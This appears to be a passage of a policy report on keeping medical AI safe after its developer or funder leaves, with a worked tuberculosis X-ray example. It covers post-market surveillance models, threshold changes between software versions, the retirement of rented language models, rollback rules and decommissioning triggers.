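The main weakness of voluntary reporting is that most people do not report. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries found that a median of 94% of side effects from medicines went unreported. People may report problems with AI even less often. A patient who gets a rash the day after taking a new pill may suspect the pill, but a patient whose X-ray an AI system wrongly cleared may not know that software read it.

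In the tuberculosis programme, the regulator could not tell from reports alone whether the software had become less sensitive or nurses had started reporting more often. With a sensitivity of 90%, the software misses 200 people with tuberculosis a year. If half of them were later diagnosed at the same clinic and nurses reported 6% of those cases, the regulator would receive six reports a year. If sensitivity fell to 80%, it would receive 12. It would also receive 12 if sensitivity stayed at 90% and a training course persuaded nurses to report twice as often.

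### What American reports on AI devices leave out

The FDA publishes its reports on medical devices in the MAUDE database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 AI devices. Two types of product, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with an app, account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The paper also attributes over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, which does not fit its own table, where the four most-reported types of product account for 82%. By either figure, the reports are concentrated in a few products.

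The number of reports is a poor guide to safety. A manufacturer with many reports may just report problems more carefully, and the database does not record how often hospitals use each product, so the microbe machine could have the most reports and still be one of the safest devices on the list.

None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. In the tuberculosis example, a regulator could not tell from reports like these that the missed cases came from one clinic after March.

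The classifications were also unreliable. Two reports are classified as deaths, but neither family linked the death to the device. One injury followed a heart test that wrongly came back negative, and the company traced the error to an analyst, not the software. By contrast, two reports about a platform that failed to send emergency alerts are classified only as malfunctions, although another such failure could kill someone.

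Better forms would solve only part of the problem, because the system collects reports of single events and many AI failures show up only across a group. Babic and colleagues give poor calibration as an example. If a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease and only 30 have it, its estimates are too high, but no single patient's result is a malfunction that a nurse could report.

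The reports are also hard to sort by cause. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used international problem codes in which one category covers both ordinary software and AI. Recall counts can miss faults too. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of recalled AI devices that left out software updates not labelled as recalls, so a company can correct a dangerous fault without adding to the count.

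Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on changes in their training data and in the conditions in which hospitals use the device. They also discuss a label, like the nutrition label on food, listing the patients on whom the manufacturer tested the device. The reports would end when the developer closed, but the label would stay with the product, so a clinic could still see, for example, that the manufacturer hadn't tested it on people with HIV.

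Few other countries publish as much as the United States. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 regulatory databases as they stood in May 2025. Most did not mark which products contained AI. Many offered only basic details such as the name and manufacturer, and Britain's public register did not disclose device names. India and China did not make their reports of harm from devices public. South Africa, the only African country in the comparison, published a list of licensed companies but no database of harm.

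A ministry that finds a fault therefore has trouble checking whether anyone else has found it. The product may also have a different name in another country. Ong, Kale and colleagues say searching these databases is like driving in severe fog. Harvey, who co-wrote the paper, has an interest in the problem because his company is building a platform that combines several regulators' data, which is a paid alternative or close to one. But anyone can easily check the gaps in the comparison.

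The EU is building EUDAMED, a shared database with seven planned parts, one of which covers reports of harm and post-market surveillance. Several parts came into operation on 27 November 2025, according to Kapp-Schwoerer and Pisacane's *Updates on the Medical Device Regulation*. Ong, Kale and colleagues expected the full system to take a few more years.

### Which regulators can act on a report

The World Health Organization (WHO) grades national regulators of medicines and vaccines from level 1 to level 4, where level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system. By August 2025, nine African countries had reached level 3: Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. In these countries, a report about a dangerous medicine has a reasonable chance of leading to action. The chance is lower in most other African countries, although some regulators below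 level 3 handle reports well.

These grades are of little use for judging whether a regulator can monitor AI. A regulator may have pharmacists and a good laboratory for testing tablets, but nobody who can examine software. South Africa reached level 3 for vaccines in 2022 and still had no public database of harm from devices in 2025. In 2023, WHO recommended that countries consider closer monitoring of high-risk AI systems after deployment, but countries would still need to find the staff to do it.

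A regulator can do useful work without an AI specialist or access to the software's code. It can keep a list of which clinics use which software, pass on a warning the same day, and order a halt. To investigate a problem, it can ask the national reference laboratory to run the software on X-rays with known answers.

A ministry can find out whether its regulator is ready by sending it a practice report. The official who receives it should be able to name every clinic that uses the software and reach each one within two working days. If the report is still unopened a month later, the ministry should not count on the regulator for urgent warnings.

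### Active surveillance of routine records

Analysts can also look for harm in records that hospitals and insurers already keep. The FDA launched its Sentinel Initiative to do this in 2008. Insurers and hospitals keep their own data in a common format, so each can run the same analysis and return only a summary. Paragon Health Institute lists some of Sentinel's successes, including warnings about bleeding from anticoagulants and heart failure from some diabetes medicines, and notes that it has also had failures.

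For the tuberculosis programme, an analyst would link the software's log to the register of tuberculosis patients and count the people diagnosed within six months of a clear result. If half of those the software missed came back in that time, the count would be about 25 a quarter. If sensitivity fell to 80%, it would be about 50, a rise far too large to be due to chance. Sorting the cases by clinic would then show that the rise came from the clinic with the new detector, even if the nurse had suspected nothing.

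This count costs much less than random sputum tests and, on these assumptions, finds a moderate fall in accuracy sooner, even after the six-month wait. But it misses people who go to another clinic or die at home, and it includes people who catch tuberculosis after their X-ray. It would also rise if tuberculosis became more common, so a sudden rise should lead to a direct test of the software's accuracy.

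AI devices have no equivalent of Sentinel. Paragon Health Institute argues that Sentinel's design does not suit AI devices well, because their performance depends heavily on local patients, staff training and rules for use. A pill has the same ingredients in every hospital, whereas two hospitals may run the same software with different cut-off scores. To make fair comparisons, analysts would need records that include the software's version and settings.

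The method needs nothing from the developer, so it still works if the developer goes bankrupt. Losing a funder is a greater threat, because records like those in Kenya's National Data Warehouse may no longer be collected once the aid ends.

A clinic with paper registers can do a simpler version. Whenever a patient is diagnosed with tuberculosis, a nurse checks whether the software cleared that person in the past six months and writes the answer in the register. In the invented programme, this would mean one or two look-ups a week in each clinic. A district officer could add up the results once a quarter.

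### Monitoring by each hospital or ministry

If the programme itself monitors the software, the data officer may notice in March that the clinic's share of flagged X-rays has fallen. The officer tells the programme manager, the reference laboratory tests the software on images from the new detector, and the manager lowers the cut-off or suspends use. They all work for the country's own health service, so they can still do this after the developer leaves, although they can no longer get a new version of the software.

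In *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue that clinicians should be at the centre of such monitoring because they are well placed to notice subtle or local errors that automatic checks miss. They also argue that reporting errors should be part of the normal working day. The article is a commentary with no new data, and its approach suits some hospitals and clinics better than others. A radiologist who reads every image after the software will notice if they keep disagreeing with it. A clinic with no radiologist has nobody to check the software's readings, so the first sign of an error may be a patient who returns months later.

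Sometimes the only monitoring is local. According to Paragon Health Institute, the FDA does not review high-risk tools that an American health system develops only for its own use, such as software that predicts sepsis. A ministry that takes over an abandoned system and changes it may be in a similar position, with no outside company monitoring it.

Some American researchers have proposed that hospitals set up formal AI units, which accreditation bodies would inspect much as they inspect clinical laboratories. Paragon Health Institute objects that most health systems could not staff them. Each type of AI needs different expertise, so a unit that understands sepsis warnings may be unable to judge software for prostate cancer. If every hospital tested the same product separately, the total cost could exceed what the developer spent making it.

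The think tank also objects that one unit would have no obvious way to share its findings with the others. In the example, the programme could correct its own cut-off in April while a hospital across the border went on missing patients with the same detector for years. Local monitoring protects a deployer's own patients if the deployer has the staff, but protecting patients elsewhere also requires a way to pass findings to other deployers.

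### Pooled surveillance

A registry collects results from many users of the same product. The clinic in the example would send its monthly figures, and the registry's analyst would see that the clinic's results had changed but other clinics' had not. If ten clinics had bought the new detector and all ten showed the same change, the analyst would immediately suspect the detector. The registry would warn every member, but it can rarely order a change, so each hospital or regulator would still have to act on the warning.

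Professional bodies run the clearest examples of post-market surveillance. The American College of Radiology's ASSESS-AI collects data on how imaging software performs after deployment. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists keeps a registry of AI products and the hospitals that use them. Ong, Kale and colleagues describe both but do not report how many faults either has found. The British registry does not measure performance, but it could help a regulator warn the hospitals that use an affected product.

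Regional regulators could do the same for small countries. The African Union set up the African Medicines Agency under a treaty that took effect in 2021, and the agency's mandate includes medical devices. It could ask one expert team to examine a fault on behalf of 20 countries. In 2025 it was still appointing its first leaders, so a ministry should not yet rely on it to investigate a report.

HealthAI, a non-profit based in Geneva, has started a network through which regulators can share safety warnings about AI. Britain's medicines regulator joined in June 2025 as the first member. The network could help a country whose regulator has no AI specialist, because a British finding could reach it within days. But members can share only the problems they detect, so the network will carry no warning about software that is used only in African clinics if none of those clinics monitors it.

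Ong, Kale and colleagues propose linking the regulators' databases. Each country would first improve its own, with standard product identifiers and a record of updates. The databases would then exchange summaries while the underlying data stayed in each country, and eventually software would search them continuously for signs of harm. They point to a WHO platform that already combines 17 registers of clinical trials. They admit that their plan would need years of funding and political commitment, and that many governments currently care more about getting new products to market.

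A data pool can outlive any developer because it belongs to the users, but it can still fail. Members may send figures late, and hospitals with bad results have a reason to withhold them. Members may also measure different things, with one counting every missed case and another only those a laboratory has confirmed. A small pool with one shared form is probably more useful than a large one whose numbers can't be compared.

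### A proposal for retesting and shared registries

The think tank Paragon Health Institute has proposed a voluntary scheme for the United States that combines several of these models. It would cover AI devices that pose a medium or high risk to patients and are "unpredictable", meaning that they can give different answers to the same input. Other devices would stay under hospitals' existing safety procedures.

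For AI devices that keep learning after they reach the market, the manufacturer would repeat its pre-approval tests on the same test cases and compare the results with the original pass mark. It would do this after one, three, six and twelve months, and then once a year. For devices with randomness built into their design, such as language models, hospitals would track wrong answers in real use.

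Both sets of results would go to a registry shared by hospitals that use the same device. Software would extract summary figures from each hospital's records, so no patient's data would leave the hospital. The hospitals and the manufacturer would review any worrying trend first, and report it to the FDA if the device appeared to be at fault. Suppliers of electronic record systems could help run the registry, and malpractice insurers might help pay for it. In return for taking part, manufacturers and hospitals might face less legal liability.

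The scheme's main attraction is its low cost, because the manufacturer already has test cases with known answers, which are expensive to prepare. Comparing hospitals also helps to distinguish a fault in the product from a problem at one hospital. Small hospitals could learn from the results of large ones without employing a specialist.

The weakest point for an orphaned system is that the manufacturer runs the retest. If the manufacturer closes, the test cases and the pass mark may be lost. A deployer can avoid this by obtaining both at the handover or including them in an escrow deposit.

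Reusing old test cases, like the programme's monthly check on known cases, also misses problems with the clinic's new detector, because stored images bypass it. The proposal lets hospitals add their own cases, but only as an optional extra that raises the cost. For a clinic in a country where nobody tested the software before approval, local cases are the most important part of the proposal.

The definition of unpredictability could also exclude fixed models, because they always give the same answer to the same input. Yet all four fixed models in Kopanitsa's study became less reliable. The think tank also treats unrepresentative training data as a reason for surveillance, which might bring some fixed models into the scheme. A model that suited its patients at first but became less reliable later could still be left out.

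The scheme also creates a conflict of interest, because a manufacturer that helps decide whether a trend is its own fault has a reason to blame the hospital. The think tank wants this review to come first to spare the FDA false alarms, but the FDA could receive the figures at the same time and wait for the explanation. Because the scheme is voluntary, the companies that most need monitoring may be the least likely to join.

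The think tank also discusses a rival idea, independent "assurance labs" that would test AI products on data from many hospitals. These labs could keep operating after a developer leaves. Critics fear that large hospitals and technology companies would dominate them, and it is unclear who would pay. Neither idea has had a full trial, and the think tank calls for pilots.

A ministry in a low-income country could adopt the registry model but have its national reference laboratory do the testing. The laboratory would hold the original test cases, add about 100 local X-rays each year, and run the retest. It would send the results to neighbouring countries that use the same software. This version would need the developer's help only once, at the handover.

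### Matching the model to the departure

The table compares how each model copes when a supporter leaves.

| Model | Developer closes | Developer drops the product but stays in business | Funder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Fails: nobody answers reports or makes repairs | Weakens: the duties remain, but the engineers may have gone | Continues only if the developer has other income |
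| National regulator | Can warn users and order a halt, but not obtain a repair | Can press the company to investigate | Continues if the regulator has its own budget |
| Routine records | Can still detect harm; someone else must act on it | Can still detect harm, and the company may help to explain it | Fails if the grant paid for the records or the analyst |
| Hospital or ministry | Can adjust settings or stop the system | The same, and can ask for a repair | Fails if the grant paid the monitoring staff |
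| Pooled | Members can warn each other and share the cost of a repair | Members can demand a repair together | Continues if members' fees cover the cost |

No model in the table is reliable after every kind of departure. Local monitoring and routine records need the least from a developer but are the most vulnerable to losing a grant. A deployer therefore needs at least two models that do not depend on the same organisation for money or staff.

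A health ministry in a low-income country should start with its own monitoring, done by someone on the government payroll, because it controls the staff and can stop the system. It should then look up each new tuberculosis patient in the X-ray log, which costs little and can find cases the system missed that other cheap checks overlook. The ministry should also agree to exchange results every quarter with two or three neighbouring countries that use the same software. It needs to report to the national regulator, but if that regulator is weak, it should also send warnings straight to the clinics. The ministry can use the developer's own surveillance while it lasts, and the contract should require the developer to share what it finds.

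A large hospital group can do more by itself because it probably has electronic records, analysts and enough patients to detect a moderate fall in accuracy. It should combine its own monitoring with regular searches of those records, send its results to a registry and report serious incidents to the regulator. Smaller hospitals depend on such groups for early warnings, so a funder or regulator could reasonably make sharing a condition of support. A group that has developed its own software should ask an outside body to review its monitoring, because it has the same conflict of interest as a manufacturer.

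A single clinic cannot measure the software's accuracy precisely, so it should choose a product that many other clinics use and that a ministry, hospital group or registry already monitors. The clinic should keep a log, report any patient whom the software wrongly cleared, and give the regulator and the registry a phone number that somebody answers. If no outside body monitors the product, the clinic should use it only where a trained person also checks every result.

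## Updating a system whose makers have gone

When monitoring reveals a fault and the developer has gone, the deployer can leave the system alone or change it. If left alone, it becomes less accurate as patients and equipment change, and less secure as people discover weaknesses in the software it runs on. Microsoft, for example, ended standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025, so a clinic laptop that still uses it may get no more security fixes. Changing the system may improve it, but nobody knows how the new version will behave until someone tests it.

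### Four kinds of change

| Change | Who can make it without the developer | What to test first | Does the law treat the result as a new product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Hospital IT staff, for the operating system; a software firm with the source code, for the AI program | Stored cases, which should get exactly the same scores | Normally not, if the answers stay the same |
| New decision threshold | The programme, if the settings are open to it | Local cases with known answers, and the laboratory's capacity | Normally not, if the instructions let users choose the threshold |
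| Retraining on local data | Engineers with the weights, the training program and permission | Old and new cases, with separate results for important groups | Often, unless the original approval covered it |
| Replacing the model | The programme, by buying another product or connecting another model | Everything, as for a first deployment | Usually |

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In the EU, a deployer that substantially modifies a system can become its legal provider. A ministry in a country without such rules could treat any change to the model itself as a new product.

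Security patches are the most urgent of the four, and usually the easiest to test. The data officer can run the 200 known cases before and after the patch. If attackers are already exploiting the weakness, the clinic can disconnect the computer from the network during the test. Some X-ray software can run offline permanently. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* describes three commercial products that researchers installed offline on a secure server.

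### What an update does to tuberculosis scores

Software that screens X-rays for tuberculosis scores them from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, depending on the product. An update can change the scores while the threshold for ordering a sputum test stays the same.

In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of the South Korean product on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tuberculosis. At a threshold of 0.217, the old version had a sensitivity of 90.4% and a specificity of 45.8%, while the new version had a sensitivity of 96.4% but a specificity of only 23.1%. The new version would have sent 570 more people for sputum tests to find 17 more with tuberculosis. Raising its threshold to 0.480 made it perform almost the same as the old version.

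A laboratory would soon notice that many extra tests, but an update can also reduce testing and miss more cases. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, compared three versions of a Dutch product in a rural South African district, where 99 people had confirmed tuberculosis. At a threshold of 40, version 6 missed 11 of them and version 7 missed 33. The share of all participants needing a sputum test fell from 45.9% to 10.3%. A manager who saw only the drop in testing might think the update had saved money.

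Refusing every update also means missing any gains in accuracy. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, tested versions 6 and 7 of the same Dutch product on 12,890 X-rays from people with symptoms in Dhaka, Bangladesh. With sensitivity held at 90%, specificity rose from 61.4% in version 6 to 72.8% in version 7. Fehr and colleagues found no clear improvement between those versions in South Africa, so a ministry cannot assume a gain in one country will appear in another.

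The thresholds needed to keep sensitivity roughly constant moved in different directions.

| Product and versions | Place | Target sensitivity | Old threshold | New threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR, 3.1 to 3.9 | Ho Chi Minh City | 90% | 0.217 | 0.480 | Codlin and colleagues |
| CAD4TB, 6 to 7 | Rural South Africa | 81%, to match a radiologist | 47 | 20 | Fehr and colleagues |
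| CAD4TB, 6 to 7 | Dhaka | 90% | 62 | 50 | Qin, Barrett and colleagues |
| qXR, 2 to 3 | Dhaka | 90% | 61 | 60 | Qin, Barrett and colleagues |

The right threshold for the same version also varies by site. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 products on 774 South Africans, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. CAD4TB version 7 needed a threshold of 3 to reach 90% sensitivity. At the Dhaka threshold of 50, its sensitivity would have been 64%.

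All these studies relied mostly on people who already had symptoms or a suspicious X-ray, so they probably overstate how many cases the software would find among everyone screened. They still show that the software's scores change between versions, because each comparison ran the different versions on the same images.

Users often can't predict these shifts. Fehr and colleagues report that developers treat the differences between versions as commercial secrets, so a programme cannot tell whether an update changed the model or only made it faster. The Vietnamese comparison would also be hard to repeat without the developer, because Lunit ran both versions itself. A deployer therefore needs its own working copy of each version it may want to compare.

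### Setting the threshold again

The most reliable method is a pilot in which everyone has a sputum test, whatever their score, as *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* recommends. The WHO method that Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues used requires 138 confirmed cases to measure an expected sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points. At the invented programme's 2% prevalence, that means testing about 6,900 people.

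A cheaper method is to run the new version on stored X-rays from people whose sputum results are known. The programme sorts the confirmed cases by score and finds the threshold that 90% of them exceed. But most confirmed cases in its archive are people the old version flagged. If the old version found 90% of all cases, a threshold that catches 90% of the archived ones might catch only 81% of all cases (0.9 × 0.9), because the new version could miss everyone the old one missed. The programme therefore also needs to include people from its random tests of those the software cleared, and to give them extra statistical weight because each represents many others who were cleared.

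In Manila, Carnimeo and colleagues set their first threshold without any sputum results. They ran the software on 641 stored X-rays and sorted the scores from highest to lowest. Radiologists had sent 224 of the people X-rayed (35%) for testing. The 224th score was 27.03, so that threshold would have sent the same number for testing. The team chose 25 at first, to miss fewer cases. Any programme with a few hundred old X-rays and a spreadsheet can do this in a day or two. The method matches the laboratory's workload but does not show how many ill people score below the threshold.

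The final choice of threshold is partly about money. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites another Philippine project in which raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would have saved 41.9% of tests instead of 24.9%, but missed an estimated 10.0% of cases instead of 4.4%. The programme manager and the laboratory should choose the threshold together and record their reasons.

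A small team should probably keep one threshold and check the system's performance in important groups separately. Old scars can look like active disease, which is a reason to set a separate threshold for people who have had tuberculosis. In Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues' study, qXR reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 0.34 in those people and 0.14 in others. Even at 0.34, its specificity in people with previous tuberculosis was only 33%. In Uganda, setting thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity, according to Chen and colleagues.

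### Retraining on local data

Changing the threshold cannot fix a model that gives many ill people lower scores than healthy ones. Retraining might, because it adjusts the model's weights using new cases. Few deployers of a licensed product have the files needed for retraining, although an escrow deposit might contain them.

Guan and colleagues describe how retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model updated with new cases gets worse at ones it used to handle, such as rare conditions or particular groups of patients. One remedy is to mix old training cases with the new ones, but this is possible only if the developer left the old cases behind.

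Local records may contain the old model's mistakes. In the tuberculosis programme, the software wrongly clears about 200 people with the disease each year, and the register lists most of them as healthy. Engineers who trained a new model on that register would teach it to clear similar people. They need sputum results from a random sample of cleared people, and a separate set of cases that they never use for training.

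For most small programmes, setting a new threshold is a better first step, because it is one number that staff can change back in a minute.

### When a supplier retires a language model

A ministry that rents a language model can't keep it unchanged for long. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised versions and perhaps two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement. In practice the notice can be shorter. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. A user in a thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum complained that this was "without required notice".

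Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Anthropic gave exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, which retires on 22 January 2027. The company keeps the weights of retired models and hopes to offer them again one day, but customers cannot use them in the meantime. A three-year programme, such as Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda, will probably have to change models at least once.

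When a model is retired, the effect on services that use it depends on who hosts the model. Requests to a retired model on Anthropic's own service fail, so users notice. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, automatically upgrades standard deployments when a version retires. In March 2026, Microsoft moved some customers on its US government cloud from a 2024 version of GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. A service whose developers have left could therefore keep answering nurses' questions with a model that nobody had tested for that use.

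The old and new versions of a model may not be available in the same region at the same time, according to Microsoft Tech Community. A ministry should save the old model's answers to its test questions well before the change, because it may be unable to collect them later.

Suppliers also shut down the tools that customers use to test and adapt a model. OpenAI scheduled its testing platform and its feature for storing instructions to shut down on 30 November 2026. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs, which retrain a model on a customer's own examples. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will become unavailable when the underlying model does.

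### From notice to replacement in 14 weeks

Suppose a ministry runs an advice service for nurses on a rented model. Its team has one programmer, one data officer and two clinicians who can each spare six hours a week. Marking an answer takes five minutes, so each clinician needs 25 hours to mark 300 answers, which takes just over four weeks at six hours a week.

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Programmer chooses a candidate model and checks its price and earliest retirement date |
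| 2–3 | Programmer adapts the instructions and runs the stored questions |
| 4–8 | Clinicians separately mark 300 answers, then settle their disagreements |
| 9–10 | Programmer corrects faults; clinicians mark 100 new answers |
| 11–12 | New model answers real questions in shadow mode, and the data officer checks for failures |
| 13–14 | One district uses the new model, then all the others |

This takes 98 days if nobody falls ill or goes on holiday. The next table shows when the team would finish if it started on the day of each notice.

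| Model | Notice | Shutdown | Days between | Replacement ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | 17 September, 12 weeks early |
| GPT-4o | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | 20 January, 6 days late |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 | 1 March, 38 days late |

During a long notice period, the recommended replacement for a model can change. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol could still use it, but would probably face another retirement sooner than if it switched to GPT-6.1 Sol.

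The ministry should therefore start before any notice arrives. Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, and the team can begin 14 weeks before that date. For Claude Opus 5.5, which will not retire before 22 September 2027, that means starting by 16 June. Somebody should also check the supplier's retirement page every month, because the warning emails go to the supplier's customer, which may still be the departed developer. Anthropic also tells people who use its models through a cloud platform not to rely on emails.

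### Freezing, switching to an open model or buying support

A deployer that cannot keep up with updates has three main alternatives. The costs below are illustrative assumptions for one national service and exclude testing.

| Option | Extra cost a year | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the installed version | $5,000 for spare computers and network protection | Drift, unrepaired security faults, and links to other systems that stop working |
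| Run an open-weight model | About $65,500: a rented server at $2 an hour ($17,520) and two engineers at $24,000 each | Worse answers than the old model's, engineers who leave, and legal duties as the provider |
| Pay another company for support | $60,000, at $5,000 a month | A company without the code or the right to change it, which may also leave |

Freezing the system is the cheapest option, and it suits X-ray software that runs on the clinic's own computers and still passes its accuracy checks. The programme should set a date to review the decision, because a frozen system can become harder to replace each year. Freezing is rarely an option for a rented model. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but they have to ask its sales team.

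The cost of running an open-weight model is easier to justify if several services or countries share the server and engineers. Before switching, the ministry should mark the open model's answers to the same questions, since independence does not make up for giving patients worse advice.

Outside support makes most sense when the ministry already has the source code. If it has only a licensed program, a support company may be able to repair the computer but not the model. Buying a different product may then be cheaper. In June 2025 WHO approved six software products for detecting tuberculosis (EATG, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025). A programme whose developer has closed therefore has other suppliers to approach, though it would still need to set a new threshold.

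### Change plans that regulators approve in advance

A regulator can approve some future changes before anyone makes them. The American regulator, the FDA, does this through predetermined change control plans. Congress gave the agency the power in 2022 to authorise these plans, and the FDA published final guidance on their use for AI devices in December 2024.

A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, such as retraining an X-ray model on images from new machines. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against pass marks and releasing it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If the FDA authorises the plan with the product, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

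An approved update plan suits software that needs frequent small updates, and it requires the manufacturer to set the pass mark before seeing the results. But the plan is part of the manufacturer's authorisation, so a hospital cannot simply use it to retrain the product on its own. The protocol also depends on the manufacturer's engineers, training data and test cases. If the company closes, the approved plan remains but nobody can carry it out. The plan also would not cover changes the company did not foresee.

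A ministry could ask for an update plan that would still work after the developer leaves. The plan would name a successor for each task, such as the national reference laboratory for testing, and the developer would hand over the test cases and pass marks at the start. The regulator would agree in advance that the successor may make the changes listed in the plan. For the tuberculosis programme, these might include setting a new threshold after a machine is replaced, but not retraining, which would need a new review.

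### A revalidation procedure

Chen and colleagues recommend locking the version in use, testing any update in shadow mode, resetting the threshold, checking the laboratory's capacity and making sure the previous version can be restored. They note that nobody has validated the full set as a procedure. The steps below adapt these recommendations to the tuberculosis programme.

1. **Record the present system.** British hospitals must already list the company, brand, current version and installation years of software that helps to interpret X-rays, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. The programme should add the threshold and other settings, save a complete copy, and check that the copy runs on another computer.
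2. **Write down the change and the pass marks.** The laboratory head, who does not run the programme, approves them before anyone sees a result.
3. **Run both versions on the same stored X-rays.** After a security patch the scores should be identical, and the remaining steps are then unnecessary.
4. **Reset the threshold on one set of local cases and check it on another.** A threshold usually looks better on the cases that staff used to choose it.
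5. **Check important groups.** These include people with HIV, people who have had tuberculosis before, and patients from each type of X-ray machine.
6. **Run the new version in shadow mode for two weeks.** The old version still decides each patient's care, but anyone whom only the new version flags also has a sputum test.
7. **Start with two clinics.** The others follow after two weeks if the results stay within the limits and the laboratory can keep up.

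In two weeks, the programme X-rays about 4,000 people, of whom about 80 have tuberculosis. Step 6 can show which version finds more cases, but it cannot measure either version's sensitivity, because people whom both versions clear are not tested. If the old version found eight cases that the new one missed, and the new one found only one that the old one missed, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 25.

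### A rule for rolling back

Rolling back means returning to the previous version. As with the alarm thresholds, the programme should agree on the rule beforehand. For the first three months, the programme manager must restore the old version on the same day if any of these happens:

- The share of X-rays flagged in a week falls outside the limits calculated for the new version.
- More than 10% of X-rays in a week have no valid result.
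- The laboratory cannot test the extra samples within three working days.
- The laboratory finds a repeated error that the old version does not make.

The programme investigates after restoring the old version, so that patients do not have to wait for an explanation.

Restoring the old version does not help people the new version has already cleared. The data officer should run their X-rays through the old version and ask clinics to call back anyone it flags. The programme sees about 40 people with tuberculosis a week. If an update cut sensitivity from 90% to 67%, the software would miss about 13 of them instead of four, and most of the extra nine could still get a test.

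If the old version has a serious security fault, staff should run it only on a computer without a network connection. If a supplier has retired it, the ministry has to fall back on a second model it has already tested, or on staff doing the work by hand.

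## Stopping the system and dealing with what remains

Rolling back works only if an earlier version is still safe to use and somebody can run it. Otherwise the deployer has to decommission the system, which means withdrawing it in a planned way and dealing with its data, its users and the work that depended on it. Decommissioning can take months, even though switching off the software may take only a minute.

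### Triggers written in advance

*Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* recommends that agencies specify beforehand what would lead them to retrain or suspend a system, because a manager deciding under pressure can easily find a reason to delay. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* gives the examples of performance below a set level and a confirmed adverse event.

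The British government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, from August 2026, is a useful model because a single failure is enough. A system counts as legacy if it meets any of seven criteria:

- Its supplier no longer supports it.
- A contract or licence has lapsed and nothing suitable has replaced it.
- The organisation has too few people who can maintain it.
- It no longer meets users' needs.
- Its hardware is unsuitable.
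- It falls below minimum security standards.
- It relies on another legacy system.

A system goes into a warning category if it will meet one of these criteria within 12 months unless somebody acts. An AI X-ray reader whose developer has closed would meet the first criterion even if all its readings were still accurate. The list covers IT in general and doesn't mention accuracy, so a hospital would have to add a criterion for it.

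For the invented tuberculosis programme, four triggers would cover most of the ways a system becomes unsafe to keep running. Someone other than the programme manager raises each one.

| Trigger | What happens | Who raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests of cleared people cross their alarm threshold, and 500 follow-up tests find five or more people with tuberculosis | The manager stops the system the same day | Head of the reference laboratory |
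| The software has a serious security fault and nobody can repair it within 30 days | The system stays off and withdrawal begins | Ministry's head of IT |
| No accuracy results for two months in a row | Checks restart within two weeks, or the manager decides in writing whether to stop | Laboratory's quality officer |
| Money falls to the cost of a safe closure | The six-month withdrawal begins | Ministry's finance director |

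The first trigger requires two alarms so that one unlucky sample does not close the service in 25 clinics. If the software still had its original sensitivity of 90%, chance would set off the first alarm about once every 37 quarters, but both alarms only about once every 3,800 quarters. Waiting for the second alarm also slows the response. If sensitivity had fallen to 50%, it would lower the chance of a stop in a given quarter from about 60% to about 46%. Some faults, such as attaching results to the wrong patients, should stop the system at once.

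The last trigger depends on a realistic estimate of the cost of closure. Running the system for six more months costs $70,000. If the programme also needs 2,000 extra sputum tests for people the software may have wrongly cleared, those add $20,000. The programme would then have to begin withdrawal when $90,000 is left, rather than $70,000.

### What British guidance asks for

*Planning for managing legacy systems and decommissioning digital healthcare technologies* is advice from the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, to organisations that adopt these technologies. It warns that post-market surveillance stops when the developer ends its support, and that a hospital may take on the liabilities once there is no identified developer. It says that hospitals buying a product should agree on a process for decommissioning it and, if known, an end date.

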